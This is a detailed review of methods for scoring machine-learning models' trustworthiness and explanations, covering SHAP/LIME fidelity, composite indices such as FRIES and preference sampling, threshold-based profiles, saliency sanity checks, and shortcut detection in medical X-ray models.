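| Neural network | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, top 3 features removed | 16.1% | 1.6% |
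| Change in output, top 10 removed | 26.6% | 4.3% |
| Change in output, top 82 removed | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Stability (R) | 0.694 | 0.738 |
| Published Trust Score | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| Trust Score with 1 − F in place of F | 0.465 | 0.427 |

Removing SHAP's top ten features affects the network as much as removing nearly everything, so SHAP seems to have found the features that matter. Removing LIME's top ten has very little effect. Ralinirina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LIME's top three features are important to the network, because F starts at 0.984 and falls as they remove more features. Scoring with 1 − F would rank SHAP above LIME.

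With this correction, XGBoost with SHAP would have the highest score of the six original combinations, 0.679, even though SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero for some of XGBoost's predictions. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues add the same tiny amount to each importance, which turns an all-zero explanation into one where all features are equally important. If the explanation stays all-zero under noise, its stability is a perfect 1. With the printed formula, a classifier that always gave the same output would get a perfect Trust Score, because removing features would not change its output and SHAP's explanation would always be all-zero.

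Ralinirina and colleagues also report that XGBoost's output changed by 38% whether they removed the top three features or 82 of them. They take this as a sign that the model is overconfident and that fidelity is no longer informative. But XGBoost may depend on three or fewer features, which both SHAP and LIME identified, in which case the explanations were very good. Removing the three lowest-ranked features would help to decide between these interpretations, since the output should barely change if XGBoost depends only on the top features.

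They also retrained each model with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The neural network's AUC dropped from 0.999 to 0.888, but its Trust Score rose from 0.729 to 0.807 with SHAP and from 0.812 to 0.835 with LIME. Much of this increase came from the reversed formula, because removing features affected the retrained network less. With 1 − F, the score falls from 0.465 to 0.441 with SHAP and stays at about 0.43 with LIME.

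No version of this score would reliably reflect the loss of accuracy, because neither R nor F uses the true labels. Neither part would penalise a shortcut. If the X-ray model relied entirely on the hospital marker, an explanation that always highlighted the marker would be both faithful and stable. The paper's broader warning, that a model with an AUC above 0.99 can have uninformative explanations, still holds because it is based on the all-zero explanations, not the fidelity formula.

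### Written explanations

A language model can classify a case and explain its answer in words. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, score such explanations of medical answers for plausibility, P, and faithfulness, F. Plausibility is similar to alignment, since it depends on how closely the text matches an expert's explanation. They combine the two as a harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F).

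The LExT score is low if either plausibility or faithfulness is low. On a set of questions about treating pain, the model Gemma had a plausibility of 0.794 and a faithfulness of 0.234. The ordinary average would be 0.514, but its LExT score is 0.362. An explanation that sounds convincing is therefore unlikely to score well if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Half of the plausibility score measures consistency, which hardly varies. Shailya and colleagues repeat or rephrase a question, measure how similar each explanation is to the expert's text, and subtract the variance of those similarities from 1. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so even the most inconsistent explanations score at least 0.75 for consistency. All six models scored above 0.96. Meditron's explanations of biomedical research questions scored only 0.284 for correctness, but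 its consistency score raised its plausibility to 0.637.

Shailya and colleagues describe three tests of faithfulness. The first checks whether an explanation answers questions that another language model derived from it, which doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In the second, a model scores well if it changes its answer after its explanation is rewritten to support the opposite one, so a model that went along with any argument would do well. The published faithfulness scores seem to leave out the first test, since nearly all of them match the average of the other two. Llama 3 has the best LExT score on the pain questions, and including the first test would lower that score from 0.66 to about 0.57.

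The third test comes closest to removing features. The model names the five words in the question that matter most for its answer, and Shailya and colleagues delete them. The model gets credit if it then replies that it no longer has enough information, so this test, unlike the Madagascar formula, rewards explanations that name features the answer depends on. It can still reward the wrong behaviour. Meditron had the second-highest score on the pain questions, 0.589, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its answering "Unknown" by default.

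The models are small and dated, but the results show that accuracy and explanation scores can rank models differently. On the research questions, MMed-Llama3, which has extra medical training, had a published accuracy of 80% and scored 0.518 on LExT. Gemma, a general-purpose model, had an accuracy of 66% and scored 0.690. Its LExT score was nearly twice what it was on the pain questions.

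## Combining several qualities in one index, and the case for keeping them apart

A model can do well on one of the measures described so far and badly on another. The X-ray model ranks its ten patients perfectly but is poorly calibrated, and nobody has yet tested it for fairness, privacy or resistance to tampering. A composite index weights the scores for several qualities and adds them up. The Trust Score of Ralinirina and colleagues is a small one that adds stability to fidelity. Larger indices are meant to cover everything that makes a model trustworthy.

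The case for an index is that it makes the hospital write down its priorities as weights, which other people can then dispute. If three X-ray models are each best at something, buying one means treating its strengths as more important than those of the other two. Without an index, these priorities still decide the purchase, but nobody states them. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, gives the example of a team that called its network-intrusion detector more dependable than its rivals because it performed best, although several rivals were simpler. Steinle points out that this is true only for users who value performance more than simplicity.

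Statisticians have a similar dispute about indices that rank countries. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote a handbook on building these indices, which cover subjects such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development. Supporters think that a single figure can summarise something real and that policymakers are more likely to notice it. Critics would keep the indicators separate, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

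### Which qualities to include

Trust indices differ in the qualities they combine. *ComplAI* (2022) uses explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and the ability to cope with changing data, and lets users choose the weights. *FederatedTrust* (2023), designed for models trained across many devices, groups more than 30 metrics under six headings. Explainability, robustness and fairness also appear in *ComplAI*, and the other three are privacy, accountability and the design of the federation.

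In *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues (2023) divide trustworthiness into four pillars. Their software computes several metrics for each pillar, converts each metric to a scale from 1 to 5, and averages the results into a pillar score. It then averages the four pillar scores, with equal weights unless the user changes them. They acknowledge that the conversion to a five-point scale can involve arbitrary decisions, so users can adjust the conversion too.

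The index was tried on two classifiers that detect cyberattacks on small internet-connected devices. Both were trained on the same dataset, but the data was prepared and split into training and test sets differently for each.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Fairness | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Explainability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Accountability | 4.0 | 2.8 |
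| Overall | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The less accurate classifier gets the higher score. That may be reasonable, since the difference in accuracy is only about one standard error on test sets of 888 and 391 cases. But accuracy is not one of the four pillars, and the less accurate classifier is at least as good on all of them. No choice of pillar weights could therefore give the more accurate classifier a higher score, so a user who cares mainly about accuracy cannot express this by changing the weights.

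About half of the gap in the overall score comes from the accountability pillar, which covers matters such as whether the developers normalised the data and how much of it they kept for testing. The fairness scores of 2.8 and 2.7 are harder to interpret because the software calculated them from different measures. For the first classifier, it averaged measures of underfitting, overfitting and the balance of classes in the training data, none of which compares how the model treats different groups. For the second, it also included two comparisons between groups.

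### Rating risks with FRIES

In *Benchmarking Trust*, Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues (2024) ask people to rate a model's risks instead of computing metrics. Their FRIES score is named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. Integrity means protection against unauthorised or untraceable changes, and safety mainly means keeping confidential information secure. They adapted the method from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to look for weak points in products and processes.

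For each of the five aspects, the rater picks one to three risks from a list. One example is that the model does not generalise to different datasets. The rater then gives each risk three ratings from 0 to 10:

- O, for occurrence, from 0 (certain to happen) to 10 (impossible)
- S, for significance, from 0 (unacceptable impact) to 10 (negligible impact)
- D, for detection, from 0 (impossible to detect) to 10 (certain to be detected)

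The score for a risk is the cube root of the product:

T = (O × S × D)^(1/3).

An aspect's score is the average of its risk scores, and the FRIES score is the weighted average of the five aspect scores, with a default weight of 0.2 each. In the paper's worked example, the risk that a model requests inputs in a biased way has ratings of 4, 4 and 8, which give a score of 5.04. The five aspects score 5.04, 5.89, 3.78, 5.43 and 4.76. With weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the FRIES score is about 5.05.

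The cube root gives a low rating more influence than an ordinary average would. Ratings of 9, 9 and 1 produce 4.3 instead of 6.3. But the five aspect scores go into an ordinary average, so four high scores can offset a very low one. Rutinowski and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule for zeros. They write that a single 0 means the model as a whole should not be trusted, but their printed algorithm sets only the affected aspect to 0. A model with an unacceptable safety risk and perfect ratings elsewhere would therefore score 8 out of 10.

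The rule for tens is also doubtful. According to the text, a 10 on any of the three ratings gives the whole aspect a 10. This makes sense for a risk that cannot occur, but a fault that is highly likely, extremely severe and certain to be detected would also get a 10. The printed algorithm overwrites this rule with the average, which would give such a fault 2.2.

### How far ten researchers agreed

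Ten machine learning researchers and users applied FRIES to three datasets and three models.

| Item | Description | Average FRIES score |
|---|---|---|
| LARa | recordings of warehouse work | 6.89 |
| YOLO | object detector | 5.81 |
| CelebA | photographs of celebrities | 5.05 |
| GoogleNet | image classifier | 4.42 |
| GPT-3 | language model | 3.19 |
| DukeMTMC | video of pedestrians | 3.12 |

The order is plausible. DukeMTMC comes last, and its creators had withdrawn it because they had filmed people on a university campus without their knowledge. But the raters disagreed most about this dataset. The middle 60% of its scores starts at 0, while two raters gave it a 5. The ratings for YOLO's safety covered nearly the whole scale. The raters agreed most about GPT-3, perhaps because they all knew it well.

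Rutinowski and colleagues see "distinct overlaps" between the ratings and conclude that the method is reliable, though they call the experiment small-scale. They do not report a coefficient of agreement, which would compare the spread of opinions about one item with the differences between items. Without one, the overlaps are weak evidence of reliability, because the ratings of ten people who all avoided the ends of the scale would overlap too. Some raters also said that the middle of the scale was ambiguous and that they could not easily distinguish a significance of 4 from one of 5.

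Another difficulty is that the raters choose which risks to include. Robustness in the worked example has two risks, which score 6.60 and 5.19. Listing only the first would have raised the robustness score from 5.89 to 6.60 without any change in the model. This matters little when independent researchers do the rating, but a developer rating its own product would have a reason to leave risks out.

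### Drawing the weights at random

FRIES requires one set of weights, and even experts often struggle to specify theirs. Steinle's preference sampling method uses many sets instead.

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Use them to compute a weighted total for every model, and record which model has the highest total.
3. Repeat this many times. A model's trust score is the share of draws it wins.

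Steinle compares this to a hiring manager who asks colleagues with different priorities to name their favourite candidate. If the user has no particular priorities, every set of weights is equally likely to be drawn. Otherwise the user can make the draws favour some qualities, slightly or strongly.

The paper's main alternative is Pareto filtering, which removes a model only if another model beats it on every quality, leaving the undominated models. Steinle compared the two methods on published language model test results from TrustLLM (21 models, 6 qualities) and DecodingTrust (8 models, 8 qualities). Both methods need only a table of scores, so they work for language models as well as classifiers.

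Preference sampling always left one model at the top. Pareto filtering left 11, 12 or all 21 of the TrustLLM models, depending on how Steinle combined more detailed results into the six qualities, and 7 of the 8 DecodingTrust models. It never removed more than 48% of the models. Any method that gives each model a number will leave one at the top unless there is a tie, but the comparison shows how easily a model can pass Pareto filtering. RedPajama passes the filter on DecodingTrust although Llama 2 is better on six of the eight qualities, including toxicity (80 against 18, where higher is better). The two tie on fairness, and RedPajama is ahead by 3 points on the remaining quality.

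Steinle also reports that, in up to 100 million draws, only 4 of the 7 undominated models on DecodingTrust and 5 of the 11 on TrustLLM ever came first. Steinle concludes that the others should not count as trustworthy, because almost no user would prefer them.

The TrustLLM figure is less reliable than it looks because it combines counts from two different runs. The 11 undominated models come from a run that averaged the detailed results within each quality. The five winners come from a run that used preference sampling at that level too, so a model got credit for safety only when it was the safest of all 21 under some weighting of the detailed results. This penalizes consistent runners-up. Ernie has the second-highest overall score when Steinle uses averages throughout, but it won no draws in the sampling run. Open Assistant is 17th by averages but won 9.8% of draws, mainly because of its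 fairness results. If the results within each quality are averaged, Ernie is the best model for a user who cares equally about safety and privacy and about nothing else. Its scores on those two average 72.7, and the next-highest average is 71.2, for a Llama 2 model.

GPT-4 came first on TrustLLM with a score of 44.9%, so it lost more than half of the draws. When Steinle made a small change in priorities, raising the average weight on privacy from 17% to 29%, a Llama 2 model took the lead with 44.0%. The score also doesn't measure whether the winner is good enough to use, since a model with no competitors would score 100%.

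### Compensation

An undominated model may never win for a reason that has nothing to do with rare preferences. Suppose three X-ray models have these scores for robustness and fairness:

| Model | Robustness | Fairness | Total with weight w on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For any w, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. C is undominated, since it is fairer than A and more robust than B, but it cannot win however many draws are made. Steinle's remark that the set of winners converges to the undominated set as the draws increase is therefore not true in general.

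Now suppose the hospital will not use any model that scores below 0.4 on either quality. Only C passes, but the method that counts wins scores A and B at 50% each and C at 0%.

The disagreement comes from compensation, where a high score on one quality makes up for a low score on another. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how large a gain in one quality offsets a given loss in another. If robustness has twice the weight of fairness, a gain of 0.1 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.2 in fairness, even when fairness is already close to zero.

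Sometimes we want a gain in one quality to offset a loss in another. A hospital can combine false alarms and missed cases in one sum if it knows how much harm each does, because a reduction in one kind of harm can offset an increase in the other. It is much less clear that better robustness makes up for a model that works badly for women, or that good explanations make up for leaking patients' records, because the people who bear the loss may not be the ones who benefit.

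A geometric mean reduces compensation. For two qualities it is the square root of their product, so A and B score 0 and C ranks first with 0.45. But it does not guarantee a minimum on either quality. A model with scores of 0.95 and 0.30 has a geometric mean of 0.53 and ranks above one with 0.50 on both, although only the second scores at least 0.4 on both. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) explain that the geometric mean is one of the power means, each of which is an ordinary average on a transformed scale, and that the same compensation takes place on that scale.

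### Scales and rank reversal

An index's priorities depend on the scales of its qualities as much as on their weights, so stating the weights does not make all the priorities explicit. If one quality varies from 0.90 to 0.95 among the classifiers being compared and another from 0.2 to 0.8, the second will largely decide the ranking even when both have a weight of 50%. Designers often rescale each quality so that the worst classifier gets 0 and the best gets 1, but the result then depends on which classifiers are compared.

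This method reproduces Steinle's TrustLLM averages, which are 65.6% for ChatGPT and 65.3% for Mixtral. Dropping Open Assistant from the comparison reverses their order, even though both beat it easily and their six quality scores stay the same. Mixtral rises to 66.2% and ChatGPT falls to 63.6%. The change comes from the rescaling. Open Assistant has by far the lowest score for machine ethics, at 26.1, and the next lowest is 47.4. Without it, the scale from worst to best covers a shorter range, so Mixtral's lead over ChatGPT on ethics counts for more.

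This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two candidates caused by a third. The designer could prevent it here by fixing the scale before looking at the candidates, with 0 at a level nobody would accept and 1 at the best level anyone could need.

Preference sampling can produce rank reversals even on a fixed scale, because similar models split wins that one of them would otherwise get alone. Suppose model A scores 1 and 0 on two qualities and model B scores 0 and 0.9. If all weights are equally likely, A has the higher weighted score in 53% of draws and B in 47%. If A's maker adds a variant that scores 0.95 and 0.1, the variant wins 21% of draws, A drops to 33%, and B leads with 46%. Steinle suspects something similar in the DecodingTrust results, where GPT-3.5 may have taken wins from GPT-4, and suggests voting theory could help.

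### An index that gives deployment advice

TrustLens' *Trust Score Explained* describes software that turns an index into a recommendation about deployment. The software scores a model out of 100 on each of four qualities: calibration, failure behaviour, bias and representation (how well the model's internal features separate the classes). The default weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. The software then subtracts penalties for serious problems and assigns a grade. An A means "production-ready profile", and a D means deployment should be blocked.

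If one of the four sub-scores is missing, the software spreads its weight over the others. Suppose a model scores 90 for calibration, 80 for failure behaviour, 40 for bias and 70 for representation, with a weighted average of 72.5. Without the bias sub-score, the average would be 83.3, so a user could raise it by not measuring the model's weakest quality.

Severe unfairness, very poor calibration or a strong tendency to be confidently wrong produces a verdict of "do not deploy", whatever the grade would have been. These minimum standards are probably the most useful part of the system, and they don't depend on the weighted average.

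### Reporting a profile with floors

The alternative to an index is a profile, which reports each quality separately and sets a minimum for those that matter. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, did this for a model that combines five learners to predict loan defaults. Its AUC of 0.954 on 6,517 test applications was the highest of the eight models they compared. They also ran four other diagnostics and compared the results with limits from their own protocol.

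| Diagnostic (lower is better) | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.117 | 0.05 | fail |
| Average change in output when inputs change by 1% | 0.078 | 0.05 | fail |
| Variation in explanations among similar applicants | 1.15 | none | low consistency |
| Difference in error rates between groups | 0.064 | 0.10 | pass |

Pratama and Tseng count three failures out of four. Strictly, there are only two, because they set no limit for the explanations, but variation larger than the average is hard to call a success.

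An index could easily have hidden these failures. If we subtract the calibration error, the change in output and the group difference each from 1 and average the results with the AUC, the model scores 0.92. The errors of 0.117 and 0.078 are 2.3 and 1.6 times what the protocol allows, but they look small on a scale from 0 to 1.

The profile also shows developers two problems to fix that they would not see from the 0.92 alone. Pratama and Tseng note that a standard recalibration on held-out data should correct the probabilities. Recalibration would not necessarily make the model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, which needs separate work.

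A profile can also include caveats. The model passed the group test, but the dataset does not record race or gender, so Pratama and Tseng compared groups defined by loan grade, income and debt. They warn that the result cannot show whether the model discriminates against protected groups. In an index, the same result would probably appear as a good fairness score.

Pratama and Tseng applied another kind of minimum requirement to written explanations. A small language model turned the SHAP and LIME results into a few sentences for loan officers. In the one case they audited, the text said that the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture increased the risk, when the combined results showed that all three reduced it. It also omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. One case cannot show how often this happens, but an explanation that reverses the facts is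 unacceptable however fluent it is. They recommend an automatic check, with a fixed template replacing any text that fails it.

### A scorecard for explanations

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a card for the explanations that come with medical imaging software. It rates them on four criteria without combining the results into one score. The criteria are explanation stability (which they call consistency), explanation alignment (which they call plausibility), fidelity, and usefulness, meaning whether the explanation helps doctors do their work better or faster. The card also describes the method, its intended users and task, and its known limitations. It rates an explanation method as applied to a particular model, so a good card does not mean that the model's diagnoses are good. The paper presents the researchers'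 own views, not agency policy.

A test of the first three criteria used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the exact location of each lesion was known. The test compared two kinds of heatmap, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. Small changes in radiation dose or rotation noticeably altered the heatmaps even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better and reflected the model more faithfully.

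Keeping alignment and fidelity apart is especially valuable. A heatmap with an alignment of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.9 has the same average as one with the scores swapped, but the developer should probably fix the model in the first case and replace the explanation method in the second.

Lago and colleagues weaken the advantage of separate criteria by testing them in sequence. An explanation must pass on consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity before doctors spend time on it, which saves money because studies with doctors are expensive. But they also describe a faithful heatmap which reveals that a model relies on patient information in the background of the image. That heatmap would fail on plausibility and never be tested for fidelity, although it contains the most important fact about the model. Developers should therefore measure fidelity even when plausibility is low, and use the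 sequence only to decide which explanations to show to doctors.

The scorecard does not set acceptance thresholds. The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), leaves them to be set and justified separately for each application, task and type of image.

### What floors can and cannot settle

Supporters of indices can fairly reply that floors are value judgements too. Pratama and Tseng do not explain why calibration error should be below 0.05, and a limit of 0.12 would have turned that failure into a pass. Floors also treat nearly identical models differently. A model at 0.39 fails a floor of 0.4 while one at 0.41 passes, even if the difference is smaller than the measurement error. If several models pass, the hospital still has to choose between them.

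A floor is nevertheless easier to discuss than a weight. A radiologist can say how often a model may miss pneumonia in children before it becomes unsafe to use, but few people could say whether fairness deserves a weight of 0.20 or 0.25, or what difference that would make. The hospital can also apply the floors first and use weights only to rank the models that pass. It should then try other reasonable weights to see whether the order changes, which is a good use for Steinle's method.

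In the three-model example, only C meets a floor of 0.4, and no model meets a floor of 0.5. With the higher floor, the hospital should buy none of them, but a ranking would still put one model first.

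## Whether a good explanation shows that a model is reliable

A model can be reliable or unreliable whether or not its explanations are faithful. For example, an explanation can accurately describe how a bad model reaches its outputs. Indices that include explainability still raise a model's score for good explanations, as if these made it more dependable.

| | Reliable model | Unreliable model |
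|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | A network that reads digits, with maps that mostly highlight the digit | A network that reads the colour of a square in the corner, with maps that highlight the square |
| Unfaithful explanation | A well-trained photograph classifier, with maps that would look the same if its weights were random | A network trained on random labels, with maps that trace the digit whatever the network has learned |

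The top row describes the two digit networks of Bang and colleagues. For the network with the shortcut, the most important pixel was inside the coloured square in 93.7% of images, so the explanations accurately described a bad model. The bottom row comes from experiments by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its predictions on new images were no better than guesses, but some explanation methods still produced maps that followed the strokes of the digit. Anyone looking at those maps might have thought the network was sound.

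A good explanation is stronger evidence of reliability if it has to be both faithful to the model and aligned with what a doctor would look at. An X-ray model with such explanations would at least be using the lung. But we would still need to know that the explanation map reflects the model, that the model uses the lung in the right way, and that it does not use something else in images nobody has checked.

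### Maps that ignore the model

Adebayo and colleagues also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel, gave very different maps. Grad-CAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to highlight broad regions, did too. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

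Integrated Gradients had a subtler problem. It averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the blank. When a digit has a black background, the pixels outside the digit match the blank, so the result there is zero regardless of the network. In an alignment score based on these maps, the top pixel would fall inside the digit for practically any network, even one that had learned nothing. Bang and colleagues avoided this by using plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which both pass the test.

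Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of network and finds that the maps change a lot when the weights are random. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as only a necessary condition for an explanation method. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, since new weights would give a new pattern.

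Maps can also become more convincing without becoming more faithful. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary networks with networks designed to withstand noise. The noise-resistant networks gave more plausible maps, but these maps did not, in general, show more accurately what the networks used.

### A limit on SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can reveal. Both methods are complete, meaning the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. Both are also linear, so if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

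Suppose a model has only one feature, the brightness of a hospital marker, and returns 0.9 for a certain image. By completeness, the marker's contribution is 0.9 minus the model's average output on the baseline. If that average is 0.5, the contribution is 0.4. It is 0.4 whether the output changes sharply with the slightest change in brightness or stays at 0.9 for small changes and falls only for larger ones. If a model's output changed just as sharply but its average was 0.9, the contribution would be zero. The contribution therefore does not show whether a small change in the marker affects the output. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because a model may ignore all but one of them.

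The theorem concerns anyone who uses contributions alone to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input, such as "it ignores this feature" and "it responds to this feature". For each hypothesis, take the rate of correct decisions that the method can guarantee. The two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The theorem has two conditions:

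- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the input with many kinds of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly.

An explanation method might work on networks trained on real data even if it can't be guaranteed to work on every model in a rich class. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether each method could identify which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.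 The image test looked at single pixels, so it is weak evidence about explanations that highlight larger regions, such as a marker or a lung.

Their alternative is to change the feature and rerun the model many times. Suppose the output can never change faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values detect such a feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 runs. Fidelity tests that remove a feature and rerun the model are a simple version of the same idea, and the theorem does not apply to them.

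### Whether aligned models do better

Even if the maps are faithful, a model that relies on the right part of the image may not perform better. Bang and colleagues computed average alignment scores for 195 ImageNet classifiers, which had between 1 million and 200 million parameters and differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Some accurate models had low alignment scores, and some models with high scores had low accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can use a shortcut inside the object, such as recognising apples only by their red colour.

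The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers made the maps. Overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers, which divide an image into patches, scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient maps tend to be made of rectangles, so the two types of network are not directly comparable. The choice between overlap and the Pointing Game mattered less, since the two measures ranked the models in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90).

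Bang and colleagues expected aligned models to transfer better to new tasks. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, using one example of each CIFAR-100 class, and found no correlation between alignment and performance. They suggest that alignment may not predict how well a model generalises, or that it may not be needed for CIFAR-100, whose images are small and usually show a single object. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A hospital wants to know whether the original model will keep working on the same task, and the experiment tests this rather indirectly, because the new classifier learns its own way of using the features.

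Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) addressed that question more directly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In their pneumonia experiment, 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one X-ray view (front to back or back to front), while most of those in the test set came from the other. A network that had learned to recognise the view instead of pneumonia would therefore do worse than chance on the test set. The researchers tried several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside regions marked by experts.

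| Training method | AUC on the reversed test set | Overlap of map and marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalty if shuffling those pixels changes the internal features | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for gradients outside the region | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The penalty on internal features greatly improved the predictions but left the maps as poor as before. The penalty on gradients gave the best maps, but the predictions were no better than chance. On an artificial task of counting crosses, better maps did accompany better predictions. On a task of detecting enlarged hearts, the results were mixed. Viviano and colleagues doubt that such maps can show whether a model has learned the wrong thing, though they note that their samples were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large.

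Their figures also partly support the opposite view. Ordinary networks trained without the misleading correlation had better maps than those trained with it, with overlaps of 0.17 versus 0.10 for pneumonia and 0.48 versus 0.40 for enlarged hearts. The test sets also differed, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that maps contain some information about shortcuts, though too little to identify the best remedy.

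Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model's confidence in a single prediction was a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. They simulated expert judgements of SHAP explanations on five datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, a prediction with a good explanation had higher confidence than one with a poor explanation in 62% of pairs. On a sleep dataset, this was true of only 24% of pairs, so the more confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations. A hospital that passes on only the model's most confident predictions may therefore pass on some of its worst explanations.

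### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Explanations are attractive mainly because they might expose a shortcut nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no signal moved more than 10%.

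When an image had a tag and the researchers knew to look for it, the faulty networks' maps showed it fairly well. On the hand X-rays, these maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But the sound networks' maps also highlighted the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for the sound network than for the faulty one (0.76 against 0.71). None of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on the blur.

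Next, they explained images without the tag, as a developer who did not suspect the tag might do. They conclude that the maps gave no sign of the fault. But on the hand X-rays, the maps from faulty and sound networks did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. This difference would be little use to a hospital, since it has only one of the two networks and a map cannot point to a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare them.

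In the digit experiment by Bang and colleagues, alignment exposed the coloured square without anyone naming it, which seems to contradict these results. But every image contained the square, and explanations are much more likely to expose an unsuspected shortcut if it appears in the images a developer examines. The explanations also need to come from a method whose output depends on the model. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can alter a model's explanations while leaving its predictive performance almost unchanged.

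### Hiding the lungs

A hospital can check for some shortcuts without an explanation. If a model can still detect pneumonia when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset, for five conditions including pneumonia. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs. Others used a rectangle around them, which also hid the heart and removed the shape of the lungs as a clue.

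Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle removed still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and higher for the other conditions. A simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, their AUC for pneumonia was near or below chance.

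A radiology resident who looked at some of the same kinds of image found two of the 35 cases of disease in those with the lungs hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because only the lungs had been removed. The networks were evidently using information that the resident could not see or did not consider relevant.

The result is strong evidence that the networks can use the wrong parts of an image, but it does not measure how much they rely on those parts when the lungs are visible. A network trained on full images was not trained on lungs against a black background, so it may perform poorly on such images partly because they are unfamiliar. The outline also cuts off tissue at the edge of the lungs that may matter. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area well beyond the outline, performance recovered nearly to the level for full images.

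Masking can miss a fault as well. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it mainly by comparing the optic disc with the cup inside it. With the disc hidden, the networks' AUC was 0.58 or lower. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, as one would hope. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for the glaucoma images alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. A SHAP map that highlighted the disc would have looked reassuring because it showed the right region, but the network may have used the wrong feature of that region.

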